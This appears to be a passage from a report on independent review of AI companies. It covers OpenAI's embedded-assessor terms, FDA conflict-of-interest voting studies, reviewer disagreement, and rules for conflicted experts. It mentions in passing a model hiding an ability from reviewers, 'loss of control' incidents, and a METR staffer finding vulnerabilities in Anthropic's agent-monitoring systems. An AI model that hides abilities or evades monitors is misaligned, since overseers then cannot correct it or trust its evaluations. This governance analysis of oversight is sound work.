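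OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for conflicts of interest and security risks. Security checks are reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but it is odd for the company under review to decide which of its reviewers have a conflict. A rival's employee clearly has one, but the company could also object to someone who has criticised it in public. A public review body would be better placed to judge conflicts of interest, leaving only the security check to the company.

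METR has somewhat more freedom in its methods, since it can design its own searches and experiments within the training run that OpenAI chose. OpenAI acknowledged that this first assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted nearly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions would have.

#### What the assessors can publish

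Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because OpenAI may use a model heavily for months before releasing it. To compensate, Transluce will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee oversees OpenAI's safety work, so it could act on findings left out of the public report, though it is hard to predict whether it would. These terms don't give regulators a right to the unredacted report.

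Apollo can likewise explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe the conditions and limits of Apollo's work as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's records, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. If there are no records, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but readers might not learn what the engineer described. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also makes the least documented failures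 the hardest to report.

#### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Most critics compared the programme with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI decide so much of what assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

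OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request formal statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, described their access as "deep" and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

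The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and people who need permission to speak to their colleagues aren't much like employees. But the programme improves on the arrangement in June, when OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's whole post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo and Transluce can now publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes and describe what OpenAI withheld from them.

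The lack of standards excuses a cautious start more than it excuses some of the particular limits. OpenAI could have let assessors read Slack messages about the models they were studying without an industry standard. It may have other reasons to be careful. California sued it in November over what the state's attorney general called "loss of control" in 80 incidents, and anything assessors publish could become evidence. That would explain some of the restrictions, but it would also make outside findings more valuable to the public.

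The programme also makes it harder for the EU's scientific panel to avoid conflicts of interest. Marius Hobbhahn, who sits on the panel, runs Apollo, which will have six people inside OpenAI while the AI Office is questioning the company. He may soon know a great deal about OpenAI's safety work that he isn't free to tell the panel.

By late November, none of the four had reported findings from the new programme. Transluce's staff were not due to start until early December, and Transluce and OpenAI planned to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

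### Comparing the reviews

| Review | Reviewers, and who chose or paid them | What they could see | Who controlled publication | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, 2025 | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang; OpenAI chose them and offered payment | Test records and details of the extra training | OpenAI's usual terms require its approval | Acted on 11 of 22 recommendations |
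| DeepMind's safety case, 2026 | Six people from a university and two other organisations | Public documents, with a brief clarification from DeepMind | The reviewers, after DeepMind had a chance to comment | None known |
| METR's report on four companies, 2026 | METR, without company fees | Internal models and unpublished information | METR, but companies could redact their information or leave | None known |
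| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | Two METR staff and one from Redwood; OpenAI invited them, and METR took no fee | Agents' messages and other records, over six days on site | The investigators issued their own report, separate from OpenAI's | Plans for better training and supervision, perhaps not because of the review |
| Accenture at Anthropic, from 2026 | Anthropic chose and pays Accenture | Employee-like access | No settled standard for reporting | None known |
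| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from 2026 | Four organisations under agreements with OpenAI; Transluce takes no fee | Selected models, data and staff | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, subject to redaction | Too early to tell |

These reviews are a poor guide to how the rest of the industry would fare, because the companies chose to take part, and a company with weak evaluations has more reason to refuse or withdraw early. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case didn't need an invitation, but they could examine it only because DeepMind had published it.

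Most accounts of these reviews come from people who took part. OpenAI reported how it had responded to the gpt-oss reviewers, METR assessed its own pilot, and DeepMind's reviewers judged the value of their own review. METR's admissions about redactions are more convincing than its praise for the exercise, because it had little to gain from making them. Outside critics have less reason to be lenient, but they have had to rely mainly on announcements. A public review body could improve the evidence by requiring the same kind of review from every company and keeping the full reports, including those from assessors who withdrew or were dismissed by a company.

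## Statistical studies and experiments on conflicts and panel judgement

Thousands of recorded votes are better evidence of whether ties to a company affect experts' judgement than reports of individual reviews. Those reports can't show whether a reviewer's ties changed the findings, because nobody knows what the same people would have written without them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has advisory committees of outside experts who often vote on whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell. An official reads out members' relevant financial ties at the start of each meeting, and the FDA publishes transcripts. Researchers have used these records for two decades to compare the votes of members with and without ties.

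### Ties and votes at the FDA

In 2005 an FDA committee considered whether three painkillers should stay on the market. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) reports that members who had taken consulting fees from at least one of the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs.

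That meeting seems to have been unusual. Lurie and colleagues examined 221 drug meetings held between 2001 and 2004, of which 76 had a clear yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. Excluding every member with a declared conflict of interest would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have changed any outcome.

Members with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without one (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). Surprisingly, the effect came from ties to competitors of the sponsor (the company seeking approval), which made members 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug. Members with a tie to the sponsor were 0.74 times as likely to vote for it, which would go against their own interests. However, that estimate comes from only 11 meetings, and its confidence interval runs from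 0.39 to 1.39, so the true effect could be large in either direction.

Lurie and colleagues also wrote, mistakenly, that each member with a tie made the meeting 10% more likely to favour the drug. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, later quoted that sentence. The calculation compares individual voters, and a small shift in one person's vote rarely decides a meeting.

The FDA raised a different objection, that members with competitor ties were voting against the companies that paid them when they voted for a drug, because approval votes usually hurt the sponsor's competitors. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), a study done under a contract with the FDA, extended the analysis to 172 meetings. It found no evidence that members tended to vote for their own financial interests.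 But the members in this wider sample declared 695 ties to competitors and only 212 to sponsors, so an effect of sponsor ties would again have been hard to detect.

In its reading, the FDA also assumes that a consultant cares only about the company paying her now. She may hope for work from other drug companies too, and a reputation for voting against new drugs wouldn't help her get it.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, had far more data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. She separated members tied only to the sponsor from those tied to both the sponsor and its competitors. Her results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. The last column of this table converts them, using an invented drug that 60% of members without ties would support:

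| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | Chance of a favourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

The type of tie therefore seems to matter more than whether a member has one. Members who owned part of only the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, also tended to vote more favourably, according to The Milbank Quarterly's press release, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* Members who received speaking fees from both sides were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members without ties. The advisory board figure is striking but is probably based on far fewer people than the others.

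*What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* (Golec and Vernon, 2009) examined 24 of the FDA's 31 drug committee meetings in 2006 and found that they had weak or undetectable effects on the share prices of the companies concerned. If a vote barely moves the share price, a member with a few thousand dollars of stock has little to gain from it. The FDA helped to fund this study too. Share prices are a poor measure of what a consultant stands to gain, because her next contract may depend on the company's goodwill even if one vote has little effect on the company's value.

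A biased vote matters only if the regulator follows the committee's advice. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA followed its advisers in most cases between 2010 and 2021. When the two disagreed, the FDA favoured approval more often than the committee did.

### Why a tie may not have changed the vote

Companies have good reason to choose advisers who already believe in their products, which could explain much of Pham-Kanter's result for advisory boards. For example, a cardiologist might decide, before anyone pays her, that a new type of heart drug works. A company developing one hears her say so at a conference and invites her onto its advisory board. Two years later, she votes to approve the drug. The records contain her tie to the company and her favourable vote, but she formed her opinion before both.

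A tie may also reflect an expert's attitudes or knowledge. Lurie and colleagues suggested that members who work with any drug company may be more favourable to the industry in general, which would explain why ties to competitors were associated with votes for the sponsor's drug. Members with ties may also know the treatment better and have sound reasons for their votes. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that a simple tally of ties would "lose some good along with the bad".

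The FDA's screening could hide an effect of financial ties on votes. The agency keeps members with the largest ties out of the meeting or stops them from voting, and it gives some others a waiver, which lets them take part despite a tie. The data may therefore leave out the members whom money would have influenced most. A weak correlation between ties and votes among those who passed the screening doesn't show that the FDA could safely stop screening.

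Studies that compare members of the same committee also miss the influence members have on each other. If an expert with a tie persuades three colleagues, all four vote the same way and the tie seems to have made no difference. Lurie and colleagues checked whether committees with a higher share of tied members were more favourable to the drug overall, and found no relationship. With only 76 meetings, 34 of them unanimous, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

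Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak positive link between ties and approval votes under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a negative link under a broader one. No regulator could assign ties to experts at random, so the nearest substitute for a proper experiment is a law that suddenly changes who may serve. Cooper and Golec found that after Congress in effect excluded members with conflicts, the average member's expertise fell sharply and members voted for approval more often.

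If money had been the main reason for approval votes, those votes should have fallen once members with financial ties were removed. The drugs that reached the committees may have improved over the same years, which weakens the before-and-after comparison, but it is still some evidence that less expert members are easier to convince.

### Are the best experts also the most conflicted?

The FDA asked Eastern Research Group, the consulting firm that extended the Lurie study, whether the agency's most expert advisers also had the most ties. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) scored 124 members on publications, citations and years of experience. Members who needed a conflict-of-interest waiver averaged 0.40 on the resulting index, and the others averaged 0.31.

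Among members with waivers, however, those with large financial interests were no more expert than those with small ones. A review body could therefore exclude the members with the largest interests and expect to lose no more expertise per person than if it excluded those with the smallest.

Eastern Research Group also looked for replacements for 17 of the members with waivers. It found 70 people whose records suggested at least as much expertise, but judged that many of them would need waivers too. It contacted none of them, so nobody knows how many would have agreed to serve. Its conclusion that a panel without conflicts was "speculative" may be too pessimistic, since seven of the 16 committees in Lurie's data had rates of declared ties at or below 20%.

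*Experts and Financial Ties*, by Kyle and Camara, used a statistical model to estimate each FDA adviser's skill separately from any bias linked to financial ties. Advisers with ties tended to be more skilled and to vote in favour of drugs more often, and removing the ties had only a small effect on the chance of a favourable vote. However, citations and research grants are crude measures of skill, and they don't show who would notice that a trial left out the hardest step.

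### Speakers with ties

The link between financial ties and opinion is clearest among members of the public who speak at FDA advisory committee meetings. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026) and found that speakers with financial ties were consistently more likely to support the drug, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. The evidence on committee members, the experts who vote, was mixed.

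Most speakers favour approval anyway, so these large odds ratios correspond to smaller percentage differences in support. If 80% of speakers without ties support a drug, an odds ratio of 3 means that 92% of speakers with ties do. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group whose researchers studied these speakers, reported an 11% difference. Selection also strongly affects who speaks. Patients who have done well on a drug want to speak, and Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had paid for a speaker's flight.

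An AI panel has the same problem if it hears from company speakers, as the OPCW's working group on AI did, even when its own members have no company ties.

Panel members can also have ties to industry through an organisation they belong to or work for. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied committee members who are active in advocacy groups funded by drug companies. They note that the FDA has given less attention to these ties than to those of its scientists. There is a similar uncertainty on the EU's scientific panel about members whose employers have contracts with AI companies.

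### When separate groups review the same work

Experts without ties still disagree a great deal. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 10% of submitted papers to two separate committees without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%.

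The 23% may slightly understate how often reviewers disagreed. It counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, although no committee made a final decision on them. Among the other 764 papers, the rate of disagreement was 27%. Many papers were borderline, however, and counting those near misses as agreements lowers the 23% to 16%.

The two committees sometimes reached opposite decisions even when each was unanimous, as happened with 24 papers. The experiment's results were much the same as those of an earlier one at the conference in 2014, in which two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*.

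Reviewers in 2021 could also flag papers for possible ethical problems, a task closer to safety review because they had to notice something wrong. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they had only three in common. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the reviewers were responding to something real in the papers. Still, whether a paper was flagged depended mostly on who reviewed it.

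Studies of grant review have found similar results. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 scientists review 25 applications to NIH in panels that copied the agency's procedure. Two scores for the same application were on average no closer than two scores for different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so they may have differed too little in quality for anyone to rank them reliably.

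Reviewers agree more when the range of applications is wider, but agreement is still low. One measure is the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 if scores depend mainly on the application and close to 0 if they depend mainly on the reviewer. *Individual versus general structured feedback* cites earlier studies that found values of 0.18 to 0.37 for the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for its Austrian counterpart. Low agreement isn't inevitable, since *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports much closer agreement among reviewers for the EU's Marie Curie research grants.

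Choosing better reviewers doesn't seem to be a simple remedy for disagreement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found that disagreement was mostly only weakly linked to reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the best ones, and greater expertise didn't help.

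Part of that gap arises because the same number of disagreements is always a larger share of the rarer verdict, which makes that verdict look less repeatable. At NeurIPS, each committee accepted about 200 papers, and more than three times as many were rejected or withdrawn. About 100 of the papers that one committee accepted were turned down by the other, which is half of the first committee's acceptances but only 15% of the second's rejections and withdrawals.

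This matters for AI reviews because adverse findings will probably be rare. If a panel clears nine evaluations out of ten, a company that fails can argue, perhaps correctly, that another panel would have cleared it. Sending every adverse finding to a second panel would answer that complaint, but it would not catch the bad evaluations that the first panel had passed.

### Agreement and accuracy

These experiments measure whether reviewers agree, not whether they are right, because there is no known correct rating of a research paper to compare their judgements with. Two panels of AI engineers could agree that a biological trial was sound because neither included anyone who knew what to look for.

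Researchers can measure how well reviewers detect errors by planting known errors in papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent papers that each contained nine major deliberate errors to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors (29%) in the first paper, and training them made little difference.

Several such reviewers can do well together if they miss different errors. If each of five reviewers had an independent 29% chance of finding an error, at least one would find it about 82% of the time. Real panels would probably do worse, because some errors are hard for everyone and people with the same background tend to overlook the same ones. The panel also benefits only if the other members listen to whoever found the error.

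### Methods of combining expert views

Panels usually combine their members' opinions through discussion, which can produce agreement without improving the answer. The Marie Curie study cites research on larger grant panels in which discussion reduced disagreement between reviewers but didn't make the final score more reliable, so a different panel might still have reached a different decision.

Structured methods are designed to keep the benefits of discussion while preserving independent views. In a Delphi survey, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used a simpler version of this by writing down their concerns before talking to each other.

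A more demanding method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, gives more weight to experts who have shown that they know the limits of their knowledge. It has several steps:

1. The organiser collects questions whose answers she knows but the experts don't.
2. Each expert gives a best estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.
3. The organiser scores the experts on how often their ranges contain the truth and how narrow the ranges are.
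4. The experts answer the real questions in the same way.
5. The organiser averages their answers, counting those of the high scorers more heavily.

For an AI panel, the test questions could come from finished but unpublished trials. Experts could, for example, estimate how many of 50 novices completed a laboratory task with a model's help. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true answer only half the time is overconfident, and her opinion of the new model would count for less, regardless of her reputation.

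Colson and Cooke (2017) compared this weighting with a plain average in 33 professional studies, testing both on questions that weren't used to set the weights. The weighted answers did better in 26 studies on a score that combined accuracy and precision. They did better because their ranges were narrower, but the plain average's ranges contained the true value more often. Cooke was also evaluating his own method. A plain average of independent estimates is probably good enough for most reviews, and it doesn't require test questions.

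### What a shared background costs a panel

A panel of five sounds much safer than one expert. How much safer depends on whether the members make different mistakes.

Suppose that five reviewers must each decide whether an evaluation supports its conclusion. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three are right 30.9% of the time (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²);
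- exactly four are right 36.0% of the time (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3);
- all five are right 16.8% of the time (0.7⁵).

These add up to about 84%. Now suppose that all five once worked for the same company. Half the time, the question involves something they learned there, and they all give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. The other half of the time, they judge independently as before. The majority is then right 0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 70%, or about 77% of the time.

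| Panel | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% |
| Three independent reviewers | 78% |
| Five independent reviewers | 84% |
| Five reviewers who share a view half the time | 77% |
| A very large panel that shares a view half the time | 85% |

The five former colleagues do slightly worse than three independent reviewers. Adding more people from the same company barely helps, because even a hundred of them could not exceed 85%.

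Working for the same employer can also make people better reviewers. If the five former colleagues were each right 77% of the time instead of 70%, their majority would be right about 84% of the time, the same as the independent panel. So before rejecting insiders because they think alike, a review body should ask whether they know enough more than outsiders to make up for it. The answer will differ between subjects such as model training and virology.

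The calculation assumes that every question has a right answer, that the reviewers are equally good and that they vote without discussion. "Half the time" is an invented figure, because nobody has measured how often AI experts with the same training share a view. The result also depends on reviewers being right more often than not. If each were right only 40% of the time, perhaps because a model had hidden an ability in a way none of them expected, a majority of five independent reviewers would be right 32% of the time.

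It also treats a shared mistake as equally likely to help or hurt the company. Five people who own shares in the company would all have a reason to be lenient, so their mistakes would tend to favour the company.

### Expert forecasts of biological risk from AI

Forecasts offer a rare chance to check experts' judgement about AI against what later happened. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records on other subjects. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

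Most of the experts didn't expect a model to do that before 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025, within months of the survey, and found that it already had.

These experts' forecasting error doesn't show that they would review a test badly, since knowing virology is different from predicting how fast AI will improve. But a panel that decides which dangers to test for next year is forecasting too. Its members should write down their forecasts so that someone can check them.

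Experts can also overestimate how much AI will help. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, far fewer novices with AI help completed the core tasks than the researchers had expected. The two cases suggest that experts underestimated how well models would answer written questions but overestimated how much that ability would help beginners do laboratory work.

The risk figures are almost impossible to check. The chance of three years passing without such an epidemic would be 96% if the true yearly risk were 1.5%, and 99% if it were 0.3%. A few years without an epidemic therefore can't show whether a panel's estimate was wrong by a factor of five.

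### How far the results apply to AI panels

Of the findings from drug committees, conferences and grant panels, Pham-Kanter's on members with ties to several companies is the hardest to apply to AI panels. Apollo Research and METR work with several competing AI developers, and those ties may cancel out when a review would help one developer at another's expense. But all the developers might prefer lenient testing standards. An evaluator who offended one by demanding stricter standards could then worry the rest, so ties to several developers would be worse than a tie to one.

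Her results on people tied only to the sponsor are more relevant to AI, because a former employee who still holds shares in one AI company has that kind of exclusive interest. Those shares might also be worth far more than the investments FDA advisers declared, which were mostly below $50,000 in Eastern Research Group's data. None of the FDA studies measured friendships or hopes of a future job, which may matter more in a small field where people often change employers.

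Reviewers on AI panels will probably disagree at least as often as reviewers at NeurIPS. Many would come from the same profession, and they would have weaker standards to apply than an FDA committee has for a drug trial. The number of flaws these panels would miss is harder to guess.

Outsiders probably couldn't repeat Pham-Kanter's study for the EU's scientific panel. They can read members' declarations of interests, but the rules don't require the European Commission to say how each member voted.

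The AI Office could run its own version of the NeurIPS experiment. For some tasks, it could appoint two groups of three from the panel's 60 members and have them assess the same evaluation report independently. Collecting enough cases to estimate the rate of disagreement reliably might take years. It would be quicker to plant ten known errors in a practice report, because two groups could read it in an afternoon and the AI Office could then see which errors each had missed.

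## Rules for managing conflicts of interest, and proposals for AI reviewers

Sometimes the only available expert on a test has a tie to the company that ran it. Bodies that judge medicines, cancer risks and science policy have dealt with this problem for decades, mostly by restricting what a conflicted expert may do.

### Roles for experts who are needed but conflicted

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, convenes working groups to decide whether a substance causes cancer. An expert who has essential knowledge but also a conflict of interest serious enough to bar them from the evaluation can attend as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists join the discussion but can't draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data, or take part in the final classification. IARC publishes participants' names about two months before a meeting, so outsiders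 have time to object.

People with ties outside industry can also be invited specialists. Christopher Portier, who worked part-time for an environmental group, filled that role at IARC's 2015 meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate.

An AI panel could easily copy this arrangement. The engineer who designed a company's biology test could explain how the company scored it, and other members could write the paragraph on whether the scores support the company's conclusion. She would still be present for the discussion, though, and people find it harder to criticise work when the person who did it is there.

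The European Medicines Agency (EMA) restricts experts according to the type of tie they have to industry, how recent it is and the role they would play, so a rapporteur faces stricter rules than someone who gives occasional advice. An expert who used to work for a company generally can't work on its products for three years, or permanently if she led a product's development. An expert who owns shares in a drug company can't be an ordinary member until she sells them. The agency can still call someone with a conflict of interest as an expert witness, who answers questions on a particular subject but takes no part in reaching the conclusion.

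An expert witness has less chance to steer a discussion than an invited specialist, but is less useful to a committee that doesn't know what to ask.

In the United States, most outside experts on federal committees count as temporary government employees. A criminal statute forbids them to work on a matter that could affect their own finances or those of close family or an employer. Small holdings are exempt, such as shares worth up to $15,000 in a listed company that is a party to the matter. For larger holdings, the official who appoints the expert can grant a waiver if the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict. With a waiver, she can vote as a full member, unlike IARC's specialist.

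The FDA normally has to publish its conflict-of-interest waivers, including the size of the interest, at least 15 days before a meeting. Congress limited the number of waivers in 2007 and lifted the limit in 2012. Publication gives critics a chance to object, but the decision still depends on an official's view that no one else is suitable, and the official may have little reason to search long for a replacement.

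The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 also requires federal committees to be "fairly balanced" in their members' points of view. Agencies can appoint some members to represent an industry or another group, and the criminal statute doesn't apply to them because nobody expects them to be neutral. A committee could therefore include both an AI company's employee and a critic of the industry. This works better for policy questions than for judging whether a laboratory trial was large enough, because disagreement between two partisans doesn't clarify the answer. The Act contains no test for balance, and federal courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce the requirement.

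The US National Academies, which write scientific reports for the government, can appoint an expert with a conflict of interest as a full committee member if they decide that the conflict is unavoidable and promptly disclose it publicly. Otherwise, the law requires them to try to keep anyone with a relevant conflict off the committee.

This rule works only if the Academies recognise the conflict. In 2017 Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported that six of the 20 members of the Academies' committee on genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts that its report hadn't disclosed. The Academies replied that the committee had complied with their policy.

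### D & A Pharma and the EU's medicines experts

In 2020 the European Commission refused to approve Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence from the French company D & A Pharma. The EMA's medicines committee had recommended the refusal. When the company asked it to reconsider, the committee consulted a group of outside experts that the agency had assembled for the case. At least one of them was a principal investigator for a rival treatment. The EMA's policy at the time allowed members of such groups to hold that role.

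D & A Pharma lost in the EU's General Court in 2022, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision and annulled the refusal. The company only had to show that the expert's tie raised a legitimate doubt about impartiality and that the agency's procedure hadn't ruled it out, not that the expert had been biased. The conflict could invalidate the decision even though the expert group had only advised a committee that itself only advised the Commission.

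The ruling affected other companies too. Apellis, which makes the eye drug Syfovre, said the EMA had moved its application back to an earlier stage because of the ruling. The agency then recommended against the drug again.

All EU institutions have a duty to be impartial, so an AI company could use the same argument to challenge a measure that the AI Office took on its scientific panel's advice. But only a company that the decision went against would have a reason to sue, and it would complain about experts with ties to its rivals, not about an expert who owned shares in the company itself. Lawsuits are therefore much better at preventing unfair harshness than unfair leniency, so a review body has to check for leniency itself.

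### The removal of the US vaccine committee

In June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. He gave "persistent conflicts of interest" as the reason.

Much of the evidence for his claim was old. Kennedy cited a congressional investigation from 2000, and had earlier pointed to a 2009 report by the health department's inspector general. That report, which covered the CDC's advisory committees in general, found that 97% of the disclosure forms from outside experts in 2007 were incomplete. An incomplete form doesn't show that an expert had a conflict, but the inspector general also found that the CDC had missed or failed to resolve potential conflicts for 64% of the experts.

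In August 2025, however, Genevieve Kanter, who carried out the largest study of votes at the FDA, and her colleagues reported that the share of vaccine committee members with a declared conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. At that rate, a committee of 17 would have about one conflicted member. The figures depend on what members declared, so they could miss some ties, but they give little support for dismissing every member.

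Reuters reported that two of the replacements had worked as paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. A search for payments from drug companies would not reveal this tie.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued the government. In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the government had probably broken the "fairly balanced" rule when it rebuilt the committee. He suspended the appointments of 13 members and the new committee's votes, and noted that only six of its 15 members seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide the case.

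A minister could cite conflicts of interest to clear out an AI panel in the same way, especially since so many AI experts have ties to companies. A review body could make this harder by defining in advance which ties disqualify a member and requiring a written finding about each person before any dismissal.

### Proposals for AI reviewers

AEF-1 is a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so evaluators are writing the rules for their own independence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) praises AEF-1's rule that anyone who directly owns shares in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does, must step aside.

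Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard has large gaps. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor of the company they are evaluating owns part of them, but the standard doesn't expressly bar the competitor from controlling them. In his hypothetical example, the co-founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves and starts an evaluation organisation with money from the same family backer. His sister then offers him a well-paid job while he is evaluating the company.

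Some of these gaps are easy to close. A standard could ask about jobs in the past two years and forbid evaluators to discuss employment with a company during a review. Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators may be lenient because they want access to the next model, which is much harder to deal with. Only a right to access that didn't depend on the company's goodwill would remove that pressure.

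The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded assessors that no AI company owns or governs and that have no other significant business with AI companies. Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture the day the letter was published, but Accenture doesn't seem to meet the condition on other business because it promotes Anthropic's tools.

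Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend cooling-off periods in both directions so that, for example, an auditor couldn't go straight to a job at a company she had just audited. This would partly address conflicts that arise when auditors hope for future jobs, which a declaration of interests can't reliably capture.

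A proposal for the NeurIPS conference has the most detailed rules for individual reviewers. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, suggest a confidential panel of five to seven people to check evidence that researchers can't safely publish. Academic members must have had no funding from a frontier AI company in the previous 24 months. Members must also withdraw from a case if any of these apply:

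- they have written a paper with the people under review in the past five years;
- they have had a funding relationship with the submitting organisation in the past 24 months;
- they hold shares beyond what an ordinary index fund would give them;
- a close family member works for the submitting organisation.

If no voting member has the right knowledge, the panel can bring in an industry researcher as a non-voting consultant, but it must record what the consultant contributed. Requiring this record improves on IARC's role, because readers can see which parts of the reasoning came from someone with a conflict of interest.

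Under the plan, the panel would keep reviews anonymous by working from material that doesn't identify who submitted it. But members can't declare a tie to an organisation whose name they don't know, so the institution hosting the review, which knows the names, would have to check for conflicts itself. Many members would probably recognise a leading company's model anyway.

The NeurIPS plan also lets an evaluation group's staff join the panel only if no single frontier developer provides most of the group's funding. A group that got 45% of its money from OpenAI and 45% from Anthropic would qualify, even though AI companies provided 90% of its funding. A limit on the total from all AI companies would be a better test of independence from the industry, but it would exclude more of the groups that know how to test models.

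Strict exclusion rules have greater drawbacks when assessors are embedded. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving assessors the same access as employees who do similar work, or as senior researchers who study how to make models behave as intended. The people best able to use that access have probably done such work inside an AI company. A blanket ban on former employees could give the deepest access to people who don't know where to look.

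In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues mention cooling-off periods, but as a way to protect companies, which don't want assessors to take trade secrets to a rival.

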